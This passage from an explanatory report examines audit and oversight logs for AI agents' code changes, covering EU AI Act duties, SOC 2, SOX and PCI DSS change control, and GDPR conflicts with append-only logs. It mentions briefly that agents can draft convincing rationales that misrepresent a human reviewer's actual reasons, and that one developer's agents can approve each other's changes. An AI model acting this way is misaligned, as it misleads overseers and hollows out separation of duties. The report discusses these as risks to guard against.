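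Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule.

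These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

CHAP could supply some of the evidence for these duties, but Shahid and colleagues say that using it doesn't make a company compliant. For example, six months of complete logs wouldn't show that the overseers had enough time to do their work.

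### Change-control audits

An ordinary software team is more likely to face an audit of changes to its systems, such as the SOC 2 audit Bashi AI was preparing for. A SOC 2 audit often covers three to twelve months, and the auditor usually picks a sample of changes from that whole period and asks for evidence on each. Agent transcripts that disappear after 30 days can't provide evidence for older changes.

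Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors therefore commonly test changes to the software that produces financial figures, which would include the shop's invoice job. They check that changes were authorised, tested and approved, and that separation of duties prevents one person from both writing and releasing a change alone. If an agent writes the migration and the same developer's second agent approves it, the record may show two accounts even though one person is responsible for both.

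PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is more specific. For each change to a production system, it requires a reason and description, the effect on security, approval by authorised people, tests, and a way to recover if the change fails. When a company relies on manual code review, the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the code's author. Management must also approve the result before release.

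None of these audits requires a disagreement log. Auditors mostly sample changes that reached production, so they would rarely see a rejected migration. A log of rejections can still help a company show that its reviewers sometimes refuse work, which a list of approvals can't do. Bypasses and gate changes are probably the most useful entries for an auditor, because they explain how a change could reach production without approval.

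### Forms, rankings and privacy

If a form requires a reason, people will type one, but it may not be the real one. On a bypass form, "urgent" or a single full stop is enough to continue. Shahid and colleagues list this problem among those they haven't solved, since recording decisions in detail could overburden reviewers and encourage mechanical approval. When someone clicked "Not useful", Google filled in most of a bug report for them, but only 10% to 60% of clicks led to a report, depending on the tool. Those reports were voluntary, so the people who wrote them probably had something to say.

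Agents can also write reasons that look better than they are. Klatt and colleagues scored architecture documents on how well readers could follow the decisions in them. Documents that people had written before the new tools scored 41%, while agents' drafts scored 72%, partly because the template required an alternative for each decision and a reason for rejecting it. An AI did the scoring, and it assessed the structure of the documents, not whether the decisions were correct. If an agent drafts the rationale for a human's rejection, that person should correct it before it enters the log, because the draft may give a convincing reason that wasn't the person's own.

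One click on a short list of categories, with an optional comment, is enough for routine rejections. The team can require explanations only when someone bypasses a gate or overrules a security warning, and have a colleague read a few of them each week. If most of the reasons are identical, either the category list needs changing or the gate is interrupting people too often.

People will also write less honestly if managers use the log to rank them. In one CHAP scenario, a partner at a law firm corrects a contract and tags the entry "junior-escalation-miss". Shahid and colleagues suggest that a count of this tag could show the firm where training is needed. The same count could enter a junior lawyer's appraisal, and nobody can delete the record. If managers in a software team rank reviewers by how many changes they reject, reviewers could reject harmless changes to look careful, or approve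 doubtful ones to avoid looking obstructive.

Even seeded faults are a poor basis for ranking individuals, because a manager could end up rewarding or warning reviewers for luck. Suppose 20 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80%, and each sees ten seeded faults. By chance alone, about two will catch all ten, and about two will catch six or fewer.

Tricorder avoided much of this by calculating its rate for each tool rather than each developer. A software team can do the same by reporting results by gate or type of change, showing seeded-fault results only to the reviewer concerned, and ruling out the log as evidence in appraisals. In the EU, AI systems that evaluate workers' performance are generally classified as high-risk under the AI Act, so a company that uses one to rank reviewers from the log could take on the duties in Article 26, including informing the workers before using it.

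Privacy conflicts more directly with append-only storage. An entry contains an employee's name and working times, and the AI output may include customers' names or orders. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can in some circumstances have their personal data erased, but nobody can erase an entry from an append-only log. Shahid and colleagues leave this conflict to future work, but they recommend keeping sensitive content in separate encrypted storage, with limits on access and retention, and putting only a reference and a hash in the log.

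The shop could then delete the customers' orders and keep the record that a reviewer rejected the migration. Hashing something short, such as a surname, would still be risky, because anyone can hash a list of common surnames and look for a match. The shop could avoid this by hashing the whole file together with a random value and deleting that value when it deletes the file. It could also log a code instead of each reviewer's name and keep the list matching codes to names separately, so that an investigator can identify the reviewer when necessary but other readers can't.
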